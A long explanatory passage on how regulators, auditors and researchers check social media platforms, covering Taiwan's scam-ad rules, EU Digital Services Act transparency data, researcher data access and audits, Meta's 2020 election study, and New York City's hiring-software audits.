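Taiwan passed a law in 2023 to deal with the same kind of scam ads, requiring platforms to verify people who advertised financial products. Meta asked for more time and got it, but the government was not satisfied with the results. A broader fraud law came into force on July 31, 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*, and new rules required large platforms to verify every advertiser.

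Meta's staff wrote that regulators in Taiwan had threatened to fine the company $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed everything Meta earned there, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to verify advertisers before the deadlines.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that stricter rules had cut investment scam ads by 96 percent and ads that impersonated people by 94 percent within a year. Meta's own tests found a much smaller effect, with scam ads falling immediately by up to 29 percent in places that required verification. Both figures may be right, because the ministry's percentages cover only two kinds of scam, and Taiwan had also built an AI system to scan Meta's ads and opened a website where citizens could report them. Still, the difference suggests that verification did not cause the whole fall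 in Taiwan.

Some of the harm also moved elsewhere. Many scammers advertise in several countries, and when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its systems showed the same ads more often to people in other countries. According to an internal document from March 2025, this preserved much of the revenue, and the harm would move too. A Taiwanese regulator who counted ads in Taiwan would have seen those scams disappear. Meta's staff concluded that verification would only move scams unless the company enforced it globally.

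Taiwan's fines were far smaller than those it had threatened. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the first was NT$1 million (about $33,000), for two Facebook ads that did not disclose who was behind them. A month later the ministry fined Meta NT$15 million (about $500,000) over 23 more cases. The ministry put Meta's total fines for 2025 at about $590,000. Opposition legislators complained in September 2026 that the average was only NT$31,000 a case, according to 三立新聞網's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢*. The threat seems to have had more effect than the fines. Still, the rule was easy to enforce in one respect, because officials could point to a particular ad and show that the advertiser's name was missing.

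The European Union may now move in the same direction. In December 2026, the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram had drawn billions of views in the EU, and it listed advertiser verification among the possible remedies. According to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million ads in the past year.

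That is another removal total. Consumer groups from 13 countries had run a more informative test, similar to jugendschutz.net's in Germany. Between December 2025 and March 2026, they reported to Meta, TikTok and Google nearly 900 ads that they believed broke EU law. The companies removed 27 percent of the ads, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟初步认定Meta诈骗广告防控违规* (2026), and rejected or failed to handle 52 percent of the reports. The result is fair evidence of how the companies respond to complaints, but little evidence of how common scams are.

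### The European database of moderation decisions

Since September 2023, platforms have had to send the Commission a "statement of reasons" for each moderation decision that affects a user. Each statement records whether the platform acted under the law or its own terms, what kind of content was involved, when it acted and whether software was involved. It does not include the post or a link to it, so researchers can count millions of decisions but can't judge whether any of them was correct.

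She can, however, check whether a platform's records add up to the totals in its transparency report. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) did this with all 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. A significant fraction of the data was inconsistent, and X's was the worst. *Automated Transparency* (2024) examined 131 million statements from November 2023 and found that the database's design left platforms much discretion over what they disclosed.

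The standard templates for transparency reports should have made the two sources easier to reconcile. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) tested this in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* by comparing the first reports to use the templates, which covered the second half of 2025, with 630 million statements from the same eight platforms. The table gives the number of times each platform acted on its own initiative to enforce its terms. The two columns should roughly match.

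| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
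| X | None | 20.9 million |

The numbers of actions in Facebook's, Instagram's and Pinterest's reports are reasonably close to those in their database records. YouTube's report contains about 176 times as many actions as its database records do. For actions that followed a user's notice of illegal content, Snapchat has nearly 1.8 million in the database and 2,961 in its report.

X filed about 220,000 statements in six months. Nearly all of them concerned "synthetic media", and X marked nearly all of them as decisions made by people, without software, on the day the content appeared. The researchers call this implausible. X typically filed a statement 31 days after the decision, although the law requires platforms to file "without undue delay". Its transparency report was more detailed and consistent than its statements, so the researchers suspect that separate teams prepare the two.

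Some figures fail simpler checks. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. It also reported that its automated moderation had a recall of 0.0015 for users' posts and 0.9996 for ads. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that a system catches, so these figures would mean that the system misses almost every rule-breaking post but almost no rule-breaking ads. YouTube more likely calculated the two figures differently, but readers can't check.

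Publicity alone has not corrected these problems. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) noted that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues found the same contradiction in the data for late 2025. Meta may define "fully automated" differently in its reports and in the database, and the researchers want the Commission to define such terms more precisely.

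They also propose that software check every report before publication. That would catch simple mistakes, such as TikTok's use of country codes in place of language codes, and it could flag totals that don't match the records. But a mismatch shows only that at least one number is wrong or that the two count different things, and a comparison can't detect decisions that a platform left out of both the report and the records. Someone would have to look at Snapchat's internal data to learn which of its counts is right.

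## Researcher access to platform data

A platform's internal records could settle questions like the one about Snapchat's counts. Companies sometimes share these records with particular researchers, usually under a contract, instead of publishing them. This access has taken five main forms.

| Form of access | Who gets it | What they receive | Who controls the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint study | Academics who work with the company | Experiments on real users and some internal data | The company and the academics, by agreement |
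| Prepared dataset | Academics who sign a data agreement | Figures the company has calculated, such as views of each link | Mostly the company |
| Monitoring tool | Journalists, researchers and anyone else the company admits | Searchable public posts | The company, which can close the tool |
| DSA access to public data | Researchers who study risks in the EU | Posts and figures that are already visible on the site, in bulk | The law, but the company handles applications |
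| DSA access to internal data | Researchers whom a regulator approves | The data they asked for in their application | The regulator, but the company can ask for changes |

Researchers can also collect data without the company's help, either by copying pages automatically (scraping) or by asking volunteers to share data from their own accounts. Le Pochat and colleagues, for example, copied Facebook's ads without its help.

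### The 2020 election study

Before the 2020 American election, Meta agreed to work with outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affect politics. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes the arrangement. Professors Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academics and chose the 15 others. Meta said it had no power to block or alter the findings, but Meta was closely involved in choosing the questions and methods. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, judged the studies rigorous but said Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

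Guess and colleagues tested whether Facebook's ranking algorithm drives political division. Facebook normally orders the posts in users' feeds to keep them on the site. The researchers recruited American adults in August 2020 through invitations at the top of their feeds. From September 24 to December 23, they gave a randomly chosen group a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while a control group kept the ranked feed.

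People with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook. They saw almost 50 percent less uncivil content, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 69 percent higher than in the ranked feed. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in polarization, knowledge of the election or political participation. In their July 2023 paper in *Science*, they concluded that social media algorithms "may not be the root cause" of trends such as growing polarization.

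Random assignment makes this good evidence about the two feeds people had at the time, but Facebook changed one of them partway through the experiment.

Around the election on November 3, Facebook introduced temporary "break-glass" measures, emergency changes to its ranking meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, 2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 of these changes and that Guess and colleagues had not reported them. To estimate the effect of the changes, Bagchi and colleagues used a different Facebook dataset, which records how often people viewed links to news sites. They sorted more than a thousand news outlets into trustworthy and untrustworthy, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check.

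The share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24 percent lower between November 3, 2020, and March 8, 2021, than in the surrounding months. That period includes 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Ratings from another service, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

As a rough illustration, suppose a chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts and a ranked feed of the same length contained 59.

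| If the emergency changes cut untrustworthy posts in the ranked feed by 24 percent | Untrustworthy posts under the ordinary ranking | Gap between the ranked and chronological feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 59 | 41% |
| For 51 of the 91 days | 68 | 32% |
| For the whole experiment | 78 | 22% |

The ranked feed beats the chronological one in every row, but its advantage could be little more than half what Guess and colleagues reported. These figures are only an illustration because the two teams measured different things. Guess and colleagues counted any post from a user with two or more reports as untrustworthy, whereas Bagchi and colleagues counted views of news links. A before-and-after comparison also can't prove that the emergency changes caused the whole fall, since people may read different news after an election. But Bagchi and colleagues note that false stories about the election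 may have surged at the time, in which case the effect of the changes may have been larger than 24 percent.

The original authors replied that their results compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used during the study, and that readers should not apply them to other periods. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, they stood by their overall conclusions and said their paper had acknowledged that changes to the algorithm might affect its interpretation. Meta told the editor of *Science*, H. Holden Thorp, that it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. Wagner's account partly supports Meta. He said Facebook had announced a change to its algorithm, but the researchers had not discussed it widely.

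Even if Meta told people about the measures, the study would still be hard to interpret. Bagchi and colleagues write that the public does not know exactly when most of the 63 changes happened or what effects they had. If a public record had dated each change, Guess and colleagues could have reported results for the weeks before and after the changes separately, and readers could have seen which version of the algorithm each result described. The researchers had registered their plan before they started, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. AI developers could fill the same gap for models by publishing dated change logs.

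Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company could adjust its algorithm to look better if it knows researchers are studying it. They offer no evidence that Meta did so in 2020, when it had an obvious reason to act against false claims about the vote. But Meta's later effort to clean up the results of ad searches that Japanese regulators were running makes the worry realistic.

A joint study can also depend on the company's own categories. In a companion experiment, the researchers used Facebook's internal software to predict whether each user was liberal or conservative. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that relying on a platform's classifiers makes findings harder to replicate, and that peer reviewers can't review a study properly unless the researchers disclose this reliance.

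### A dataset that left out half its users

Researchers who receive a finished dataset have even less chance to see how the company made it. Two American academics founded Social Science One in 2018 to negotiate access to Facebook's data. The project arranged for approved researchers to use a large dataset that showed how many users had viewed, clicked on and shared each link posted on the site. Facebook had added random noise to the numbers to protect users' privacy, and the noise also made small errors difficult to spot.

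In September 2021, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* reported that Facebook had apologized to the researchers for an error in the data. The American figures were supposed to cover all users in the United States but left out about half of them, because they included only users whose political leanings Facebook could detect. Facebook blamed a technical mistake and said the figures for other countries were correct.

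The missing users had probably engaged less with politics than the rest. A study of how often Americans came across political misinformation could therefore have presented findings about the politically active half of Facebook users as if they applied to all users. Collecting more months of data would not have helped, because the same people would still have been missing.

Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, discovered the problem by comparing the dataset with Facebook's report on widely viewed content, published that August. The figures did not match, and only Facebook could explain why. Giglietto could see that something was wrong without access to Facebook's systems, but only because he had a second set of figures that covered the same activity.

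Bagchi and colleagues later used this link dataset to critique the election study. They had a data-sharing agreement with Meta, which took no part in their work. When they published in 2024, Facebook had not updated the dataset since 2022, so nobody could use it to run the same check on the 2024 election.

### The end of CrowdTangle

X ended free access to its data for academics in 2023. Meta closed CrowdTangle the next year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The tool had listed Facebook's most popular posts. It had also let journalists follow public pages and groups and see, often within minutes, which posts were spreading.

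Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, which has some advantages, such as showing how many times people viewed a post. But Meta opened the new tool mainly to researchers at universities and nonprofit organizations, which shut out most newsrooms. This matters because journalists had found many of the stories that embarrassed the company, and a newsroom can't wait weeks for approval when a false story is spreading just before an election.

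When the European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, it said it suspected that closing CrowdTangle without an adequate replacement would leave outsiders unable to monitor that June's European Parliament elections in real time. Meta then added public displays to CrowdTangle for the elections and shut the tool down in August.

### Public data under the DSA

Article 40 of the DSA requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the European Union to provide some of this access, which was previously voluntary. It gives researchers two main routes to the data.

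The first, Article 40(12), has been in force since 2023 and covers data already public on the site. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* explains that platforms must provide this data "without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible. Researchers apply directly to the company, so a company may have to decide whether to help people who want to study its failings.

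X lost the first case about how companies handle these applications. On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined it 120 million euros, in the first decision to find that a company had broken the DSA. According to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026), one breach concerned the blue checkmark that X sells, which the Commission considered deceptive and likely to expose users to impersonation scams. Another concerned X's ad library, which was not transparent or reliable enough for researchers to use. The third was X's failure to give researchers proper access to public data. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that this breach accounted for 40 million euros of the fine.

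The Commission objected to nearly every stage of X's process. X had defined eligible researchers too narrowly, reviewed applications slowly, tightly limited how much data researchers could collect, and blocked them from gathering public data themselves. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* explains that the decision means other platforms can't use high prices to restrict research, turn researchers away because of their affiliation or location, or ban scraping by contract. Scraping is especially important because it lets researchers check whether the data a company supplies is complete.

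In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's revised plan for remedying its DSA breaches. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had judged X's first plan inadequate overall (MLex, *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission*, 2026). X has until January 2027 to carry out the revised plan under closer supervision. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, calls the outcome a victory for researchers, but only if the changes last.

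In October 2025 the Commission similarly announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had set up burdensome procedures for requesting public data and often left researchers with partial or unreliable results. Meta disagreed and said it had already changed its tools to comply. TikTok said it had given access to almost 1,000 research teams, and argued that loosening its safeguards could conflict with European privacy law. The privacy concern is fair, since thousands of public posts collected together can reveal a great deal about a person. But it doesn't explain why data that TikTok had already agreed to share would be incomplete.

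Applicants' own reports suggest that platforms differ widely in how often they approve data requests. The Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin runs a tracker where researchers can record what happened to their requests. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026), which summarizes a March 2026 talk about the project, reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. People who had a bad experience may be more likely to report it, but this would not easily explain such a large gap between two platforms. The approval rate also doesn't show whether the data is complete. Researchers have repeatedly found gaps in the official data when they compared it with copies they had scraped.

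### Applying for internal data

The other route, Article 40(4), covers data that the public can't see, such as a platform's records of which posts users reported. It has been open since late October 2025. An application goes through several steps:

1. A researcher applies through an online portal, and explains which data she needs, for what period and why.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base decides whether she qualifies. If she applies through her own country's regulator, that office gives an opinion first.
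3. If she qualifies, the regulator sends the company a formal request for the data.
4. The company can ask the regulator to amend the request, for example because it would expose trade secrets.
5. The company provides the data under agreed security conditions.

Regulators have 80 working days to vet an application and draw up the formal request. Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, does most of this work because Meta, TikTok, X and Google all have their European bases in Ireland. It handled 15 of the 25 services the law covered in 2025, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

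Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions for access to platform data. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must be able to keep the data secure, and may request only the data their research needs. The project must study either "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or the spread of illegal content, or how well platforms reduce those risks. The researchers must also promise to publish their results free of charge.

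These conditions are hard to meet in practice. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their application failed. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool did not reliably supply, and for internal data, including the posts users had reported and TikTok's instructions for enforcing its rules.

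The team applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. On February 19, 2026, they learned that they had failed five of the seven conditions. Their documents were not in a language the Irish regulator could accept, so they had not proved that they were academics. The regulator also wanted stronger evidence of their independence and security arrangements, a better justification for the data and time periods, and a clearer account of how they would publish results without revealing personal data.

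Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had prepared the application like a request for research funding, when it was a legal case that needed help from their universities' lawyers and security staff. They had also applied before the regulators published much of their guidance. They accept that such sensitive data requires strict safeguards, but point out that if a contract bars researchers from sharing the data outside the team, other scientists can't check the findings.

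Applicants also have to ask for data without knowing exactly what the company holds. Platforms are supposed to publish catalogs of their data, but the researcher Katrin Weller described these as underdeveloped and superficial in a September talk, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). The law also doesn't define "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that companies exploit this by taking the word to mean ready-made, anonymous statistics. On that reading, TikTok's enforcement instructions might not count as data, although they could explain more about its decisions than any table of removals.

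Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and the topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that a Commission official said regulators were getting closer to granting access after a difficult start. But they had not approved any applications by mid-September, nearly eleven months after the portal opened, according to Bruns. Careful vetting could account for some of the delay, and many early applications may have been as incomplete as the Dutch team's. Still, the internal-data route had not yet helped anyone outside the companies find a problem.

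The DSA now also covers one AI product, ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a search engine because the law has no category for large AI services. A researcher studying how often ChatGPT flatters people in real conversations could therefore ask a regulator to request that evidence from OpenAI, provided she could show that the flattery posed a systemic risk in the EU.

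## Platform risk assessments and independent audits

Auditors already have access to the internal data that the DSA promises researchers, who are still waiting for it. At least once a year, each of the largest platforms must hire an independent auditor, supply all the data the auditor needs to check whether the platform obeys the law, and publish the results.

### From self-assessment to enforcement

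The audit is one step in a yearly sequence:

1. The company assesses the systemic risks its service creates in the EU, which also include harm to children and to fundamental rights. It must do the same before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks, and it must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds.
2. It chooses and pays an auditor to check whether it met its obligations under the DSA.
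3. The auditor gives an audit opinion on each obligation. The opinion can be positive, positive with comments, negative, or a disclaimer, which means that the auditor reached no conclusion. An auditor who finds faults also recommends changes.
4. The company publishes the risk assessment, the audit and a formal reply. It can reject a recommendation if it explains why.
5. The European Commission can investigate, accept binding commitments from the company, or fine it.

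A fine can reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). The Commission makes its own findings, so the audit result alone does not determine whether a company is penalized.

OpenAI will soon go through the same sequence. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, reports that ChatGPT must comply with the EU rules by the end of December 2026. Some newer laws impose audit requirements directly on AI developers.

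### What the auditors checked

Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first audits in late 2024. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviewed all 19 and found that auditors mostly checked procedures when assessing the risk obligations. They looked at whether the company had documented a process, linked each risk to a countermeasure and kept the right paperwork.

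The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment. They did not say whether any particular feature should have had one. Judging that would have required deciding how large an effect counts as "critical", which the law does not specify.

Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that auditors mostly let the companies decide what the law's terms meant. In Facebook's audit, EY copied the text of the law and added Facebook's own definitions where it had any. Their contract said EY would not give "opinions of legal interpretation". The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content, and Facebook's threshold started at seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient. But the audit made the threshold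 public, so outsiders can now challenge it.

Leaving the definitions to the company can also hide a problem. Platforms must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's version did not stay switched on, but EY did not mention this. EY had declined to say what a genuine choice requires, so it had no reason to look for the fault.

The auditors did little testing of their own. EY described inspecting a single submission to check that Facebook confirms receipt of users' notices. Holznagel found no sign of larger tests like jugendschutz.net's removal test in Germany. In YouTube's audit, EY stated that it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their audits.

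### Three duties, tested differently

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors tested three duties that depend on algorithms. It draws on the public versions of the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform ranks their feed | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the setting was available and easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
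| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, without figures | Accepted the age that users state | Gave a disclaimer on the broader duty to protect minors, and left age detection unexamined |
| Allow no ad targeting based on sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation | Checked that advertisers could choose only from approved categories | Relied on advertisers' contractual responsibility for their data | Tested whether the system blocks ads with forbidden keywords |

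A setting can be easy to reach yet barely change the feed. A check based on stated age won't catch a 14-year-old who signs up as an adult, and a keyword test would miss an advertiser who reached the same people through their viewing habits. Whether two platforms get the same audit opinion therefore may not show whether they behaved the same way.

Solarova and colleagues also noticed that KPMG reached negative conclusions on TikTok where it admitted the limits of its evidence, while EY reached positive ones without publishing any accuracy figures. This pattern comes from only four reports, but if it holds more widely, companies get more favorable conclusions from less candid auditors.

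Auditors can't safely rely on a platform's own account of its algorithm either. Earlier research that Solarova and colleagues cite found that TikTok gave users "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for recommending 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

The researchers propose that auditors also use dummy accounts. To test the rule on ads to minors, they would create accounts with the same interests but different stated ages, 14 to 17 in one group and 18 to 25 in the other. Software would use each account for up to an hour a day over 20 days and count the ads that matched the account's interests. If the younger group did not see significantly fewer matching ads, the researchers would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

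That last inference is hasty, because a small test can miss a real difference, and an ad can match a teenager's interests because it appears beside a video on the same subject. The researchers acknowledge that dummy accounts behave less naturally than people and that such studies are hard to replicate. Still, their method records what a platform does over several weeks, which the audits they read did not.

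### X replaces its auditor

FTI Consulting (2024) audited X between March and August 2024. The Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, partly over its systemic risk obligations, but FTI still gave opinions on those obligations. It was the only auditor in the first round to issue negative ones.

According to Albert, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X told FTI that it had assessed its data risks separately but failed to produce that assessment. FTI could not confirm that X had kept the documents behind its assessments, or that they had ever existed, so FTI reached no conclusion on whether X had met its obligation to keep them.

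FTI also criticized how X assessed its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X counted the policy only as a way to reduce risk. FTI thought X should also have considered whether leaving the posts up created risk.

In its formal reply, the *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk. It cited the Commission's open investigation and the law's uncertain meaning, and argued that the Commission might disagree with FTI. The uncertainty was real, but X did not need a ruling from the Commission to hand over a document it said it already had.

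For the second round, X hired BDO, which belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group had advised auditors that, in many cases, they should not give an opinion on obligations that the Commission is investigating. BDO followed the advice and withheld its conclusions on those obligations.

As a result, X went from several negative opinions to none. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) notes that BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. But that overall opinion reflected only what the Commission had already announced, and readers could not learn from BDO's opinions whether X had fixed the faults FTI found.

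The DSA allows companies to change auditors, and some other EU rules require it so that auditors do not grow too close to their clients. There is no proof that X chose BDO to avoid criticism. But of the 19 companies in the first round, only X and AliExpress switched, and X could have predicted from the industry group's guidance what BDO would do. If the law had required BDO to follow up each of FTI's findings, X could have changed auditors without those findings being dropped.

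Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that FTI also rated another client, Pornhub, non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people toward less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Tough auditors can report such failures publicly, but only the Commission can make a company act on them.

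### Whether auditors should wait for the Commission

In the first round, auditors issued disclaimers on the risk obligations of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission was investigating those platforms. EY's audit of Facebook left out 14 provisions of the law, including some on complaints, manipulative design and access for researchers.

The auditors' stated reason is that the Commission may have important evidence they have not seen. Albert thinks they also fear that a client or regulator could hold them liable if the Commission later contradicts their opinion. Auditors also lack settled benchmarks. An accountant can check a company's books against detailed accounting standards, but nobody has established how thoroughly a platform must study its effects on "civic discourse".

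Holznagel replies that the DSA requires auditors to assess compliance and makes no exception for obligations under investigation. EY could not blame a lack of access, because it wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. If confidentiality were the problem, the company could black out parts of the public version. Holznagel accepts that auditors who interpret the law for themselves will sometimes disagree, as lower courts do, but thinks the disagreement would help settle what the law means.

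Holznagel is right about evidence. Any audit opinion depends on the evidence the auditor has seen, and an auditor can state that limit and still report its findings, as FTI did. The fear of liability is harder to dismiss. An auditor gains little by giving an opinion first, and the Commission had not formally objected to the disclaimers when Albert wrote.

This caution can leave serious problems unexamined, as the AliExpress case shows. In the first round of audits, KPMG issued a disclaimer on AliExpress's risk obligations. In July 2026 the Commission fined the company 550 million euros, the largest DSA fine until then (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*), for breaching the same obligations. According to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*, the Commission found that sellers could easily get around AliExpress's product checks by listing goods in the wrong category. An auditor could have tested for that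 weakness by submitting a few mislabeled listings, without access to the Commission's files.

### Why better opinions may not mean better compliance

KPMG compared the opinions that auditors gave on individual obligations in the first two rounds.

| Opinion | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

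Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* cites these figures and describes "measurable improvements in compliance". KPMG, which audits some of the platforms, calls the figures a steady improvement in audit outcomes. KPMG's description is safer because audit outcomes can improve without any change in the platforms.

The percentages add up to 100 in both years, so they appear to leave out every obligation on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Suppose auditors give 100 opinions in the first year, split as in the table. The next year no platform changes anything, but the auditors withhold conclusions on five of the 11 obligations that had received negative opinions. Of the remaining 95 opinions, 76 percent are positive, 18 percent are positive with comments and 6 percent are negative. The negative share falls by as much as it did in KPMG's figures, only because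 auditors reached fewer conclusions. X's change of auditor had this effect on a small scale.

The two rounds also covered different companies. Four of the 23 in the second round were new, including Stripchat, a pornography site that received only positive opinions. Temu, a Chinese marketplace, and XNXX, another pornography site, had not published an audit by December 2025, so KPMG could not count them. (The Commission later fined Temu 200 million euros and has since backed its plan to comply, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026).)

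KPMG's averages also give a minor obligation as much weight as a major one. Every company in the second round got positive opinions on having a contact point for authorities, but only 30 percent got them on the duty to reduce systemic risks. Many companies also got positive opinions on their procedures for giving approved researchers internal data, although no researcher had yet been able to request any.

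The way auditors group their opinions also affects the share that are negative. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions in the first round to the highest share of any platform in the second. Its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion once for every obligation in the article, so a single failure could count several times.

Some platforms probably did improve. Negative opinions on ad libraries, which auditors can open and search, fell from roughly 63 to 19 percent. Over the same period, negative opinions on how platforms tell people what happened to their notices rose from 15 to 43 percent. The share of platforms with a negative opinion overall hardly moved, from 84 to 83 percent. The separate results are more useful to a regulator than the overall share because they show where to look.

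### The risk assessments themselves

An auditor who checks only the process can approve a risk assessment that overlooks the main risks. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, reviewed how platforms assess their effects on civic discourse and found the treatment "often superficial". The companies wrote a good deal about elections and disinformation but largely overlooked other subjects, such as how they identify political ads or whether they remove too many political posts.

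In the first official review, the Commission and national regulators read the assessments to identify the most prominent and recurrent risks across the EU, according to Scott (2025) in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*. Such a list helps regulators set priorities, but the public cannot learn from it which companies assessed their risks badly.

Many third-round reports came out in late 2026, and they suggest that clearer standards help. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, so readers can judge the companies against a standard the companies did not write.

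Other parts are still hard to use. TikTok reported that it labeled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70 percent of them automatically. As with a count of removed posts, readers can't tell how many AI-generated videos it missed. X discussed fake sexual images mainly as something people make elsewhere and post on X, although it was under investigation over images that its own chatbot, Grok, had allegedly generated.

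Meta's assessments show that a company can report a risk year after year without fixing it. In its preliminary finding on scam ads, which Meta rejects, the European Commission said that Meta had identified the risk in its first four annual assessments and that the risk had stayed largely unchanged. It also found that Meta had not properly analyzed common tactics, such as AI-generated videos of public figures claiming to have made money from an investment. EY might have caught the problem in the first audits of Facebook and Instagram, but it reached no conclusion on whether either platform met these risk obligations.

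### Facebook's earlier privacy assessments

In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about their privacy. The resulting order, which became final in 2012, required an independent professional to assess Facebook's privacy program every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, with the FTC's approval, and paid it for the assessments.

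In 2014, a personality quiz app collected data about Facebook users and their friends, and its developer passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. The company learned of the transfer from a newspaper article in December 2015 and asked the firm to delete the data, but the full scale became public only in March 2018.

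PwC's assessment of Facebook's privacy controls covered February 2015 to February 2017, the period in which Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. The assessment concluded that the controls were working effectively enough to give "reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information. The redacted copy made public in 2018 did not show whether PwC had known about Cambridge Analytica.

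PwC had mainly examined whether Facebook operated the controls that Facebook itself had described. A company can pass such a test even if its controls do not address the main danger, which here was what outside developers did with the data after they got it. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy program, which is what PwC had assessed, and Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty.

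### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City tried to avoid vague standards in Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The rules for Local Law 144 specify how to calculate an "impact ratio." If a tool selects 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool.

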